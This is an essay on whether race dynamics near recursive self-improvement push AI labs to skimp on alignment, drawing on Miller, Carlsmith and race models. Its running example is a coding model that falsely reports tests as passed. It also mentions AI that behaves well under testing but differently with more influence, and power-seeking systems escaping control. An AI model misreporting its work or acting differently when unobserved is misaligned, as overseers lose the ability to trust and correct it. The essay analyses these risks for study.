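# Competitive pressure near recursive self-improvement: whether markets come to reward less aligned AI

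## The claim and the terms it depends on

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, sell access to their models, and a model that does what customers want generally earns more than one that does not. The claim is that this incentive weakens, and may reverse, once labs expect AI that improves itself. Building such AI first would then matter more than sales, and a lab that paused to make its systems more trustworthy could lose the lead to one that did not pause.

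Suppose a lab has finished a coding model that, in about one task out of two hundred, reports that a test passed when it never ran the test. The engineers think another month of training would remove most of this fault. If the lab means only to sell the model, waiting would lose it a month of sales and perhaps some customers to competitors. But if the lab released the model now, a firm that used it for ten thousand tasks would get about fifty false reports, and some would come to light when the firm's own products broke. The lab would then risk refunds, cancelled contracts and a reputation for software that makes things up, so it may well decide to wait.

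If the same model also designs the lab's next model, waiting the extra month becomes riskier, because each improvement speeds up the next and a rival that uses the month may gain a lead that keeps growing. Customers' complaints matter less by comparison. But the false reports now enter the lab's own research records. Out of ten thousand experiments on the successor, about fifty carry results that nobody obtained, and a few of those may concern whether the successor is safe. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, one of the leading labs, raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Self-improvement therefore makes it riskier both to take the extra month and to skip it, and much of the disagreement over the claim is about which risk grows faster.

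By late 2026, the labs treat the choice as a practical one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has sped up progress across the industry. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Leaders of rival labs, and some of their own researchers, say they want a slower pace. Yet the companies appear to see a prisoner's dilemma, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies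 compete on safety. If the claim is right, that strategy works while customers decide who wins, but stops working once winning depends on who reaches recursive self-improvement first.

### Alignment and helpfulness

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend, including when nobody checks. Helpfulness is how well a model serves its users' requests, and customers can partly observe it. The two overlap a good deal in ordinary use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the sort of answer they rated highly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, counts this method both as progress in alignment and as key to training the early AI assistants.

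They differ when the customer cannot see what the model did. A model that falsely reports a passed test looks more helpful than one that admits it skipped the test, at least until someone runs the test. Pachocki makes a related distinction between goal alignment (whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given) and value alignment (whether it holds to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar). On this view, future systems need to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them.

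This distinction affects what markets can reward. Pachocki says that training which rewards good behaviour can be very effective in the average case but brittle in situations the training didn't cover. Routine customer requests mostly fall within the average case, while inventing new ways to train models falls well outside it. The alignment that sells best today may therefore differ from the alignment that self-improvement would need. Alignment in this sense also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people outside the lab, since a system could faithfully serve a lab with bad aims.

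### Self-improvement and the lead it could give

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, traces the idea back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

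It is less clear where recursive self-improvement begins. Conitzer describes a working group of AI safety researchers who tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would make sense, but soon found that they had different things in mind. One question is whether it counts if people still carry out some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer notes already seems to describe the present. Another is whether it counts if people only supply hardware and approve proposals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats weak loops, with people still involved, as arguably already running. Kahn reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday, where an agent is a model that works through a task over many steps. That figure measures effort, which is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes.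 Anthropic keeps the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

The claim does not depend on whether the process counts as recursive self-improvement. A lab has reason to hurry as soon as being ahead helps it get further ahead, even if a person approves every step. The claim would be weakened if self-improvement soon ran out of momentum. *From AGI to ASI* allows that it may fizzle out fairly quickly, because feedback and evaluation methods may not scale fast enough at the quality required, and because making better chips takes physical work that research can speed up only so far. In that case, the leader's advantage would last only a few months before competitors caught up.

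The other extreme is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals, commercially or politically. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that the first company to build AI that is generally smarter than people might gain a market advantage that its competitors could never overcome. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, which others might use to justify a race to superintelligence, is a reason not to race. If superintelligence promises one state such an advantage, they say, racing towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems.

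The claim about markets requires only a large enough prize, meaning what a lab gains by reaching recursive self-improvement first beyond what it would earn by getting there at the same time as its rivals. A lab that expected to lead its market for ten years, but to gain no military power, might still value that prize more than anything its customers would pay for another month of alignment work.

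### Internal deployment and the uses of computing power

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is also for sale. Some papers, including *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), use the term more narrowly, for models that only the developer can use. According to the paper, a model that stays inside the company may run with fewer safeguards and may have permission to alter code or launch training runs. It also produces none of the outside signals that a product does, such as user reports, press coverage and the attention of competitors. Customers cannot cancel a contract over faults in a model they have never used.

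Stix and colleagues argue that a company has good reason to invest in safety before a public release, because safety improves its reputation and makes the product more useful. These incentives are weaker for internal use, and a lab could eventually gain far more from using its best model for research than from selling access. They call their comparison of safeguards speculative, since outsiders know very little about how labs run models internally. They also say little about the lab's own interests as a user. A research team that relies on a model's reports wants them to be true, and it may be better placed than most customers to notice when they are not.

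Internal and external uses draw on the same computing power, or compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute among three uses: serving customers, who pay for models to answer questions and write code; capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Chip time spent on one use is unavailable for the others. Gan's starting point, an illustrative scenario rather than data from any lab, gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

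The choice between these uses is real because chips can be moved from one to another, though with some difficulty. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", and notes that Anthropic also warns there that leased or dedicated infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly.

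The lab with the faulty coding model can take the compute for the repair from capability research or from customers. Taking it from capability research delays the next model. Taking it from customers makes their service scarcer but keeps capability research on schedule, and a lab that no longer cared much about sales could accept that. The repair would still leave the lab slower than it could have been, because the customers' chips could have gone to capability research instead. If the lab must finish the repair before it can trust the model with the successor, extra chips may shorten the wait but won't remove it.

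### What "rewarding less aligned AI" can mean

The phrase covers three different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in view.

The claim may mean that labs devote less money, staff time and calendar time to alignment, and a smaller share of their compute. The evidence would be their budgets, which are easy to misread. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a lab that cut its safety share from 5 to 3 percent over half a year would finish with a fifth more safety compute than it had at the start. Whether that was enough would depend on how fast the danger had grown. Legitimate safety research can also advance capability, and an outsider will have trouble telling safety work from capability work.

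The claim may mean that labs use models they know to be less aligned. The usual evidence is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues describe experiments with such models as current industry practice and say that the public does not get access to them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a helpful-only model may do exactly what a researcher asks and report on it honestly, even when no one is watching, and a model that refuses every dangerous request may still lie about its tests. Switching off refusals removes a safeguard against misuse by people. Showing that a lab knowingly used a less aligned model would require a case in which the lab found something like the false test reports and used the model anyway.

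Or it may mean that buyers or investors favour the labs that do these things. Martin points out that AI stocks fell in the days after the heads of several labs called for a slowdown. This suggests that investors dislike delay, but not that they want less aligned models, which most of them could not identify anyway. Shareholders who reward speed may get less alignment without asking for it. A lab might also cut corners because no customer or shareholder can see it doing so, even though all of them would object.

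Evidence for one of these meanings is therefore not evidence for the others. For example, one cannot infer what a lab's investors prefer from its budget, or how honest its models are from a falling share price.

### Five conditions

The claim in its full form, that the incentive reverses, needs five things to be true together.

1. Alignment earns money today. If customers pay only for capability, self-improvement has no commercial incentive to weaken, and whatever alignment labs now provide has some other cause.

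2. The prize for arriving first outgrows sales. This depends on how long a lead lasts and on how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. A loop that fizzles, or a rival that catches up within weeks, keeps the prize small.

3. Alignment work costs speed. The capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system aligned is known as the alignment tax. It could be negative. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has generally been bound up with general progress in AI, and a lab that cannot believe its model's reports may find research slower for it.

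4. Labs ignore enough of the catastrophe risk. In Gan's model a catastrophe at any one lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain, so each has some reason for care. But each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The part that falls on others, which the lab leaves out of its reckoning, is what Gan calls the hazard externality.

5. Developers foresee all this early enough to act on it. A lab that recognised the prize only after someone had won it would have gone on serving its customers in the usual way until then. Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement in the belief that nothing else will keep it at the frontier. That is good evidence that expectations already steer one lab's research. It is not evidence that the lab is trading alignment away, and the same essay hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

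All of these are matters of degree, and they trade off against one another. If the prize is large enough, even a small alignment tax could lead a lab to go ahead with less aligned AI, while a lab that took the whole danger into account might hold back even from a prize worth many times its sales. A milder claim, that customers lose much of their influence over how labs behave, requires only that alignment earns money today, that the prize outgrows sales and that developers see this coming. Those conditions alone don't push labs away from alignment. Labs feel that push when alignment slows them down, and they resist it to the extent that they count the danger as their own. The two most serious objections to the full claim concern these last two points: a lab may need aligned AI to win at all, and a catastrophe that would ruin every lab may give all of them a reason to stop.

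## How the payoff to a lab changes when winning could end ordinary competition

The incentive to please customers weakens most if winning could do away with money altogether. The economist James Miller worked through this possibility in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a 2012 chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The chapter is an early statement of the reversal, and it begins with the people who finance a lab.

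### Three outcomes, one of which investors ignore

Miller considers a firm trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind. The attempt can end in one of three ways. The firm may fail, and its investors lose money. It may earn a fortune because its AGI does enormously profitable work in an economy where money still has value. Or the AGI may improve itself so quickly that money becomes worthless, an outcome Miller calls "foom". Money could lose its value because everyone is dead, because nothing is scarce any more, or because whoever is then in charge distributes wealth without regard to who owned what before. Foom can therefore be wonderful or terrible, but either way, people's earlier investments make no difference to them.

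Suppose the firm can choose between two plans, with invented numbers, and that the foom in plan B would kill everyone.

| | Riches | Failure | Catastrophe | Chance of riches, given that money survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10 / (10 + 90) = 10% |
| Plan B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 10 / (10 + 10) = 50% |

Anyone choosing on behalf of the world would pick plan A, but an investor compares the firm's shares with a safe asset such as a government bond. Suppose that for every dollar invested, the shares repay five dollars if the firm gets rich and nothing if it fails, while the bond returns the dollar. The catastrophe would make the shares and the bond equally worthless, so the investor considers only the outcomes in which money still has value. In those outcomes, the shares repay an average of 50 cents under plan A and $2.50 under plan B. Investors therefore buy the shares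 under plan B but not under plan A, even though the firm is no more likely to get rich under B.

In Miller's starkest example, investors find a firm with a 1 percent chance of riches, a 1 percent chance of failure and a 98 percent chance of foom as attractive as one with even chances of riches and failure. They are indifferent to catastrophe, so the firm's share price could hold steady or rise while the danger grew.

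Heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that OpenAI's website once told investors they could lose everything and should think of their money as a donation, partly because nobody knows what role money will play once AGI exists. An investor who reasoned as Miller describes would ignore the uncertainty about money's role, since it would apply equally to every other investment.

### Why a firm might avoid friendly AI

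In this literature, friendly AI means AI that would stay well disposed towards humanity even after an intelligence explosion. Miller concludes that even if researchers had already worked out a framework for building it, a firm in need of capital might deliberately choose a design incompatible with that framework.

The reasoning is that small investors gain from their shares only if the firm gets rich, so before investing, they want assurance that a firm with a working AGI would keep it under control and sell its services. A firm with a friendly AGI could not credibly promise this, because once the AGI existed, everyone, including the investors, would rather let it improve itself and bring about a utopia. A firm whose AGI would kill everyone if it improved itself can make the promise credibly, so the unfriendly design is easier to finance. If the firm then sets off an intelligence explosion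 by accident, disaster is more likely than it would have been with the friendly design.

This part of the argument is the least convincing, because it depends on investors who would welcome utopia when it came but would pay nothing towards it, and on an AGI that improves itself only when the firm allows it. In a note, Miller also allows that a firm might adopt the friendly framework if doing so made failure less likely and did not guarantee that an explosion the firm chose to set off would be utopian. This exception could cover much real alignment work, because a system that does what its developers intend is often one that works.

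### Why anyone would fund it

In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Muehlhauser asked Miller why investors who fear a catastrophe wouldn't withhold their money. Miller compared the situation to a mine that probably holds a precious metal but may also hold a monster, which would destroy civilisation if the digging woke it. An investor who refuses to fund the digging doesn't stop it, because people who don't believe in the monster will fund it, and if this company gave up, another company or some country's military would dig instead. Since the investor faces the monster either way, they might as well own some of the metal.

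On this view, a self-interested investor should consider how much their own money changes the danger. Suppose a project with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe is raising $80bn, and the danger is proportional to the money raised. An investor who withheld $10,000 would lower the risk by one chance in ten million. The investors could stop the project if they all withheld their money, but each controls only their own share.

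Miller argues that people who believe in a coming utopia rarely act as if even a tiny influence on the outcome were worth having, though it might seem so when the stakes are this high. Many of them think that donations to a particular research institute would make a good outcome more likely, yet they still spend money on holidays and sweets, as Miller admits to doing.

Miller then applies similar reasoning to rival firms, without the formal models used in later work on AI races. Nobody knows how powerful an AGI must be to be useful, or how powerful it can be before it escapes control. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy to build and apt to escape, or hard to build and fairly tame. A rival will destroy the world 80 percent of the time if AGI is apt to escape, and never if it is tame. A firm's own choice matters only if the rival has not already destroyed everything. Out of 100 possible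 worlds, that leaves 10 in which AGI is apt to escape and 50 in which it is tame. The firm should therefore plan as though the chance of a tame AGI were 50 in 60, or 83 percent, and it will make its system more powerful than it would without a rival.

If several firms succeed and have to share the market, each has less to gain and so has a reason to take fewer risks. Miller finds that the net effect on risk-taking could go either way. The direction is clear only when coming second is itself a serious harm, as it might be for two rival militaries, and then each side takes more risk.

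### Hanson's objections, and what a stock listing changes

In a short reply printed with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that the conclusions follow but finds the assumptions extreme and unlikely. Miller imagines one firm developing a whole system in one go and remaking the world before anyone can react. Hanson later told Muehlhauser that he found it more plausible to imagine a whole industry where each firm makes a small part of the product, competes with several others to make it, and improves it a little at a time. Money would keep its value in such an industry, and customers would keep their influence. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book on the subject, Hanson also doubted that one human-level AI could become more powerful than the rest of the world combined within weeks.

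Miller conceded in the interview that the analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is sufficiently improbable, and that the history of technology favours Hanson, but he still thought there was a significant chance of an explosion. The industry's development since then partly supports Hanson. In a letter quoted in *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's limit on investors' profits had made sense when one effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". But having many labs at the start doesn't rule out one of them getting far ahead later.

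Hanson also objects that an ambitious, high-risk AI project seems more likely to come from a private firm than from one listed on a stock exchange. According to a figure Hanson cites, 83.2 percent of private firms are managed by a controlling shareholder. Such an owner would probably take into account scenarios in which money is destroyed because, unlike a small shareholder, the owner can change how likely those scenarios are.

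Leading labs have begun to go public. Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), the kind of small investors Miller had in mind. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing, but Altman said in September that it would not happen that year because events in AI safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

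A listing like this changes who supplies the money more than who is in charge. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the sale, describes a company whose founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The law also requires the company to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The people who control each lab are therefore free to consider a catastrophe that small shareholders would ignore, and to that extent Hanson's point still holds after the listings.

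Control does not remove the need for capital, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, against $131bn on hand. If Anthropic has to raise much of the difference by selling new shares, and buyers don't price in the risk of catastrophe, then slowing down could make that money more expensive to raise.

A founder may also believe that a rival will pursue recursive self-improvement anyway. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it and would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A founder who thinks this way may take the risk of catastrophe seriously and still conclude that stopping alone would do little to prevent it.

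### A less extreme case, with invented numbers

The reversal can happen even if money still has value and no single firm takes over the world. The figures in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose two equally advanced labs might be racing to reach recursive self-improvement. The winner of such a race would gain $1,000bn if no catastrophe occurred, and the chance of avoiding one is 80 percent. One lab is considering another month of alignment work, perhaps to stop its coding model from reporting tests that it never ran. The extra work would increase the lab's sales by $4bn, but if there is a race, the delay would reduce its chance of winning from 50 percent to 48.125 percent.

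1. If the race is on and the lab skips the month, its expected prize is 50% × 80% × $1,000bn = $400bn.
2. If the race is on and the lab takes the month, its expected prize is 48.125% × 80% × $1,000bn = $385bn.
3. The month therefore costs $15bn in expected prize if there is a race, and nothing if there isn't. It brings in $4bn either way.
4. If the lab puts the chance of a race at *p*, the month is worth $4bn − (*p* × $15bn). This reaches zero when *p* = 4/15, or about 27 percent.

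A lab that puts the chance of a race at 10 percent comes out $2.5bn ahead by taking the month. At 50 percent, it would lose $3.5bn. Only the lab's estimate differs between the two cases, since the customers are the same and pay the same premium for alignment.

The size of the prize matters in the same way. The month costs 1.5 percent of the prize, so even a lab certain of a race would take the month if the prize were below about $267bn.

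Suppose the month also makes a catastrophe less likely, which the calculation so far has left out. Each percentage point of risk it removes adds 48.125% × 1% × $1,000bn, or about $4.8bn, to the lab's expected prize. Removing 3.1 points makes up for the $15bn loss, because a 48.125 percent chance of winning combined with an 83.1 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe is worth the same $400bn as before. At 3.1 points or more, the reversal disappears, and the month pays however likely the race is, even without the extra sales. If the lab also counts the $4bn from customers, about 2.3 points are enough.

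So the decision can depend on whether a month of work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19 percent or to 17 percent. No lab can measure the risk that precisely, and a lab eager to go ahead can easily persuade itself that the month would only cut it to 19 percent.

The calculation also counts a catastrophe only as the loss of the prize, but Hanson's controlling owner would presumably value survival too. If the owner valued it at a further $500bn, each point of risk removed would be worth $9.8bn, and the month would pay for itself if it removed about 1.5 points, even without any benefit from sales.

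The careful lab leaves its rival's gains out of its calculation. The $15bn it gives up in expected prize goes to the rival, so the two labs together lose nothing. Each point of risk removed is worth $10bn to the pair, but the lab that does the work receives less than half of that. The rival receives the rest, which is a small example of the hazard externality. If both labs had to take the month, each would keep its even chance of winning and its customers' money.

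All of this assumes a positive alignment tax. If the month instead improved the lab's chance of winning, the lab would face no trade-off.

### Why people might use a system they distrust

Miller's later essay, *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on there being a single winner or on money becoming worthless. It treats the danger from AI as pollution on the largest possible scale. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, and a city can regulate smoke, but global pollution requires agreement between governments, which is much harder to get. AI's benefits also come immediately, while the harm would come later, and people disagree about whether it will come at all.

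Workers in the essay reason much as the investors do in the earlier chapter. An engineer who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can still justify staying, because somebody nearly as good would take the job. Even if everyone involved understood the danger and would accept much less wealth to reduce it, competition could keep them all at work. Miller suggests letting AI firms collude to slow down, but admits that they might become too powerful. Readers' comments under the essay object that firms in such a pact would have a strong incentive to cheat. They also point out that a chief executive has far more control over a firm's resources than an engineer does, so an executive who wants to survive can't as easily argue that somebody else would do the same.

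In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asks why anyone would deploy an AI system that will end up seeking power in ways its developers never intended. Often the people deploying it won't know that it will. Those who suspect it may still expect to profit before the trouble starts or to contain it when it does, or they may want to stop someone else from deploying a similar system first. Some might knowingly accept a modest risk of their own deaths, as people have done before for power, military victory or a cause.

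Carlsmith illustrates the temptation by imagining chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people, which design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping humans and would seize power if it got them more food. There would still be strong pressure to use them during a pandemic, and anyone who refused would fall behind competitors who used them. This argument depends much less than Miller's on a sudden explosion or a single winner, so Hanson's first objection barely weakens it.

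Carlsmith gives considerable weight to the limits on the temptation to deploy misaligned AI. People only want systems that are useful. If developers could not stop cleaning robots from killing cats, the robots would probably be unprofitable and few would be deployed. Failures can also be expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20bn directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith therefore expects few people to deploy systems that misbehave openly. The greater worry is a system that performs well in every test but behaves differently once it has more influence. A lab under pressure would find such a system hard to resist, because it would be as useful as an aligned one and have no visible fault to repair.

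Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but Carlsmith sees no race to the bottom on safety among them, possibly because customers, regulators and the courts have set a high enough minimum standard. Those pressures apply mainly to what a company sells, and much less to a model it uses only to design the next one.

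## Race models in which labs trade safety for speed

The invented example of a lab weighing another month of alignment work treated the rival's plans as fixed, but real rivals respond to each other. If one lab skips the month, the other has more reason to skip it too. Researchers use race models to try to work out where these responses settle.

In these models, each lab chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Moving faster raises a lab's chance of finishing first, but also the chance that its system causes a disaster, which would hurt every lab, including the careful ones. The modellers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own.

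### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race has this structure, a claim it identifies as a central tenet of the case for racing. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how large the danger is, and the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* presents a version of the game simple enough to calculate.

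Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A side that wins with an aligned system gains 1, and the other side loses 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both sides lose the same amount, which is 9 in the table below.

| What happens | Payoff to this side if the chance of disaster is 5% | Payoff if it is 20% |
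|---|---|---|
| Both sides pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the other pauses | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both sides build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side pauses, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 percent, each side does better by building whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each side still does better by building if its rival builds, but would rather pause if it trusts its rival to pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. The game changes from the first kind to the second when the chance of disaster equals W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. With these payoffs, that threshold is 10 percent.

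The result therefore depends heavily on how the people in charge weigh winning against avoiding disaster. A reader commented under the essay that someone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might place enormous value on building it quickly. If that person valued winning as highly as avoiding disaster, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to a 50 percent chance of disaster. In some other races, both players prefer, at least in the short run, that everyone cuts corners. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn more in each round than two careful ones, and the dilemma appears only when their payoffs include the accumulated risk of ruin.

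Building and pausing are the extremes, though. A lab that has decided to build still has to decide how careful to be.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the race model that several later ones extend. Each lab has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The lab with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, the AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the other labs' safety levels.

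A lab values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the lab gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between labs. At an enmity of 0, a lab doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can be high even without ill will, if losing would badly hurt the loser. An owner who cared only about a lab's shares might put it near 1, while one who also cared about surviving would put it far lower.

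The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A lab can gain at most one point by abandoning all its precautions. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does if they range from 0 to 0.5.

Suppose two labs have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 on a scale that runs to 2, and that enmity is 1. The outcome depends on how much the labs know.

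1. Neither lab knows any capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, since a lab can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard the problem is. If a lab lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes the wins it would have had anyway more dangerous, which costs the same amount divided by *n*, the number of labs. Gain and cost balance at *s* = µ / (*en*), with a ceiling of 1. Here that is 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, so both labs take full precautions. The stronger lab wins by 0.6 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.

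2. Each lab knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. It chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Stronger labs can afford more care, because they expect to win anyway. The two labs choose 0.8 and 0.6, the stronger one wins by 0.8 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent.

3. Both labs know both capabilities, so they know that the gap is 0.4. If the stronger lab chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker one could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1. That would give the weaker lab almost a 10 percent chance of success, which beats a rival's victory worth nothing. The stronger lab therefore goes down to 0.4, where the weaker one can't overtake it even with no precautions at all. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, up to 1. The chance of disaster is now 60 percent.

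The same lab wins in all three cases, and in the third it gives up precautions only to keep its rival from overtaking it. Both labs would have been better off if they could have agreed to keep those precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula in which each lab's expected payoff, before the labs know who is stronger, is proportional to the expected safety of the race. In the two-lab example, that payoff averages about 0.29 when both labs' capabilities are public and would be 0.5 if both took full precautions.

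### What makes the race more dangerous

The 20 and 60 percent belong to one pair of capabilities. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that labs might have:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill counts for less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
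| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five labs | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Each row after the first changes one factor. The danger grows when skill counts for less (a lower µ), because a shortcut is then more likely to decide the race. As µ approaches zero, labs take no precautions at all. Armstrong and colleagues see little anyone can do about this except favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Enmity is easier to reduce, since rivals can build trust, share discoveries or merge.

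Adding labs usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each lab knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak labs are the ones that skimp on safety, and a weak lab is less likely to win when it has more competitors. If µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two labs and 4.0 percent with five. This is a weak argument for encouraging new competitors, because it applies only if skill dominates in the technology and labs don't learn one another's capabilities.

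The effect of information surprised the modellers most. In every row of the table, the race is safest when labs know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for labs to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. At an enmity of 0.1, knowing everyone's capability is safer, because most leaders then see that they are far enough ahead to take full precautions.

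### Decisiveness and what labs know about each other

In this game the highest score wins for certain, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put luck in. They write about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but the choice between safety and performance is the same. The first contestant wins with probability

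exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a contestant's capability minus its safety level, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 88 percent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches the certainty of the older game.

Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the outcome depends more on small leads in performance and less on luck. Labs then have more to gain by giving up precautions for a little extra performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when labs don't know each other's capability, unless there is no risk to begin with. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. In their simulations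 of this second case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly when decisiveness is very high.

They also correct the earlier conclusion about information. Contestants who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the leader will probably win anyway, but those who learn that they are close cut their precautions sharply. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below 6 and more dangerous above it. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, so openness can start to do harm even when the outcome of the race is far from certain.

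The switch happens because close rivals quickly become more careful when luck matters more, since each then gains less from a shortcut. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak contestants who take risks because they fear being behind, and a slightly larger role for luck doesn't change their behaviour much.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical examples. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. Sputnik had the opposite effect, because public proof that the Soviets were slightly ahead in satellites led President Eisenhower to make a delayed American project a priority again. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness.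 In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing key results. Secrecy and spending grew as the estimates narrowed. These cases were picked to illustrate a model, and the Manhattan Project fits it badly in one respect. It kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which fear of a close rival can't explain.

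A large gap between contestants doesn't always make a race safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, contestants can wait while they learn how to make a technology safer. If the two are bitter enemies and the laggard is behind but still capable, the laggard cuts corners to stay in the race, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A large gap therefore makes the race safer only if the laggard has no realistic chance of winning or could accept losing.

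### Labs that find they are level near the threshold

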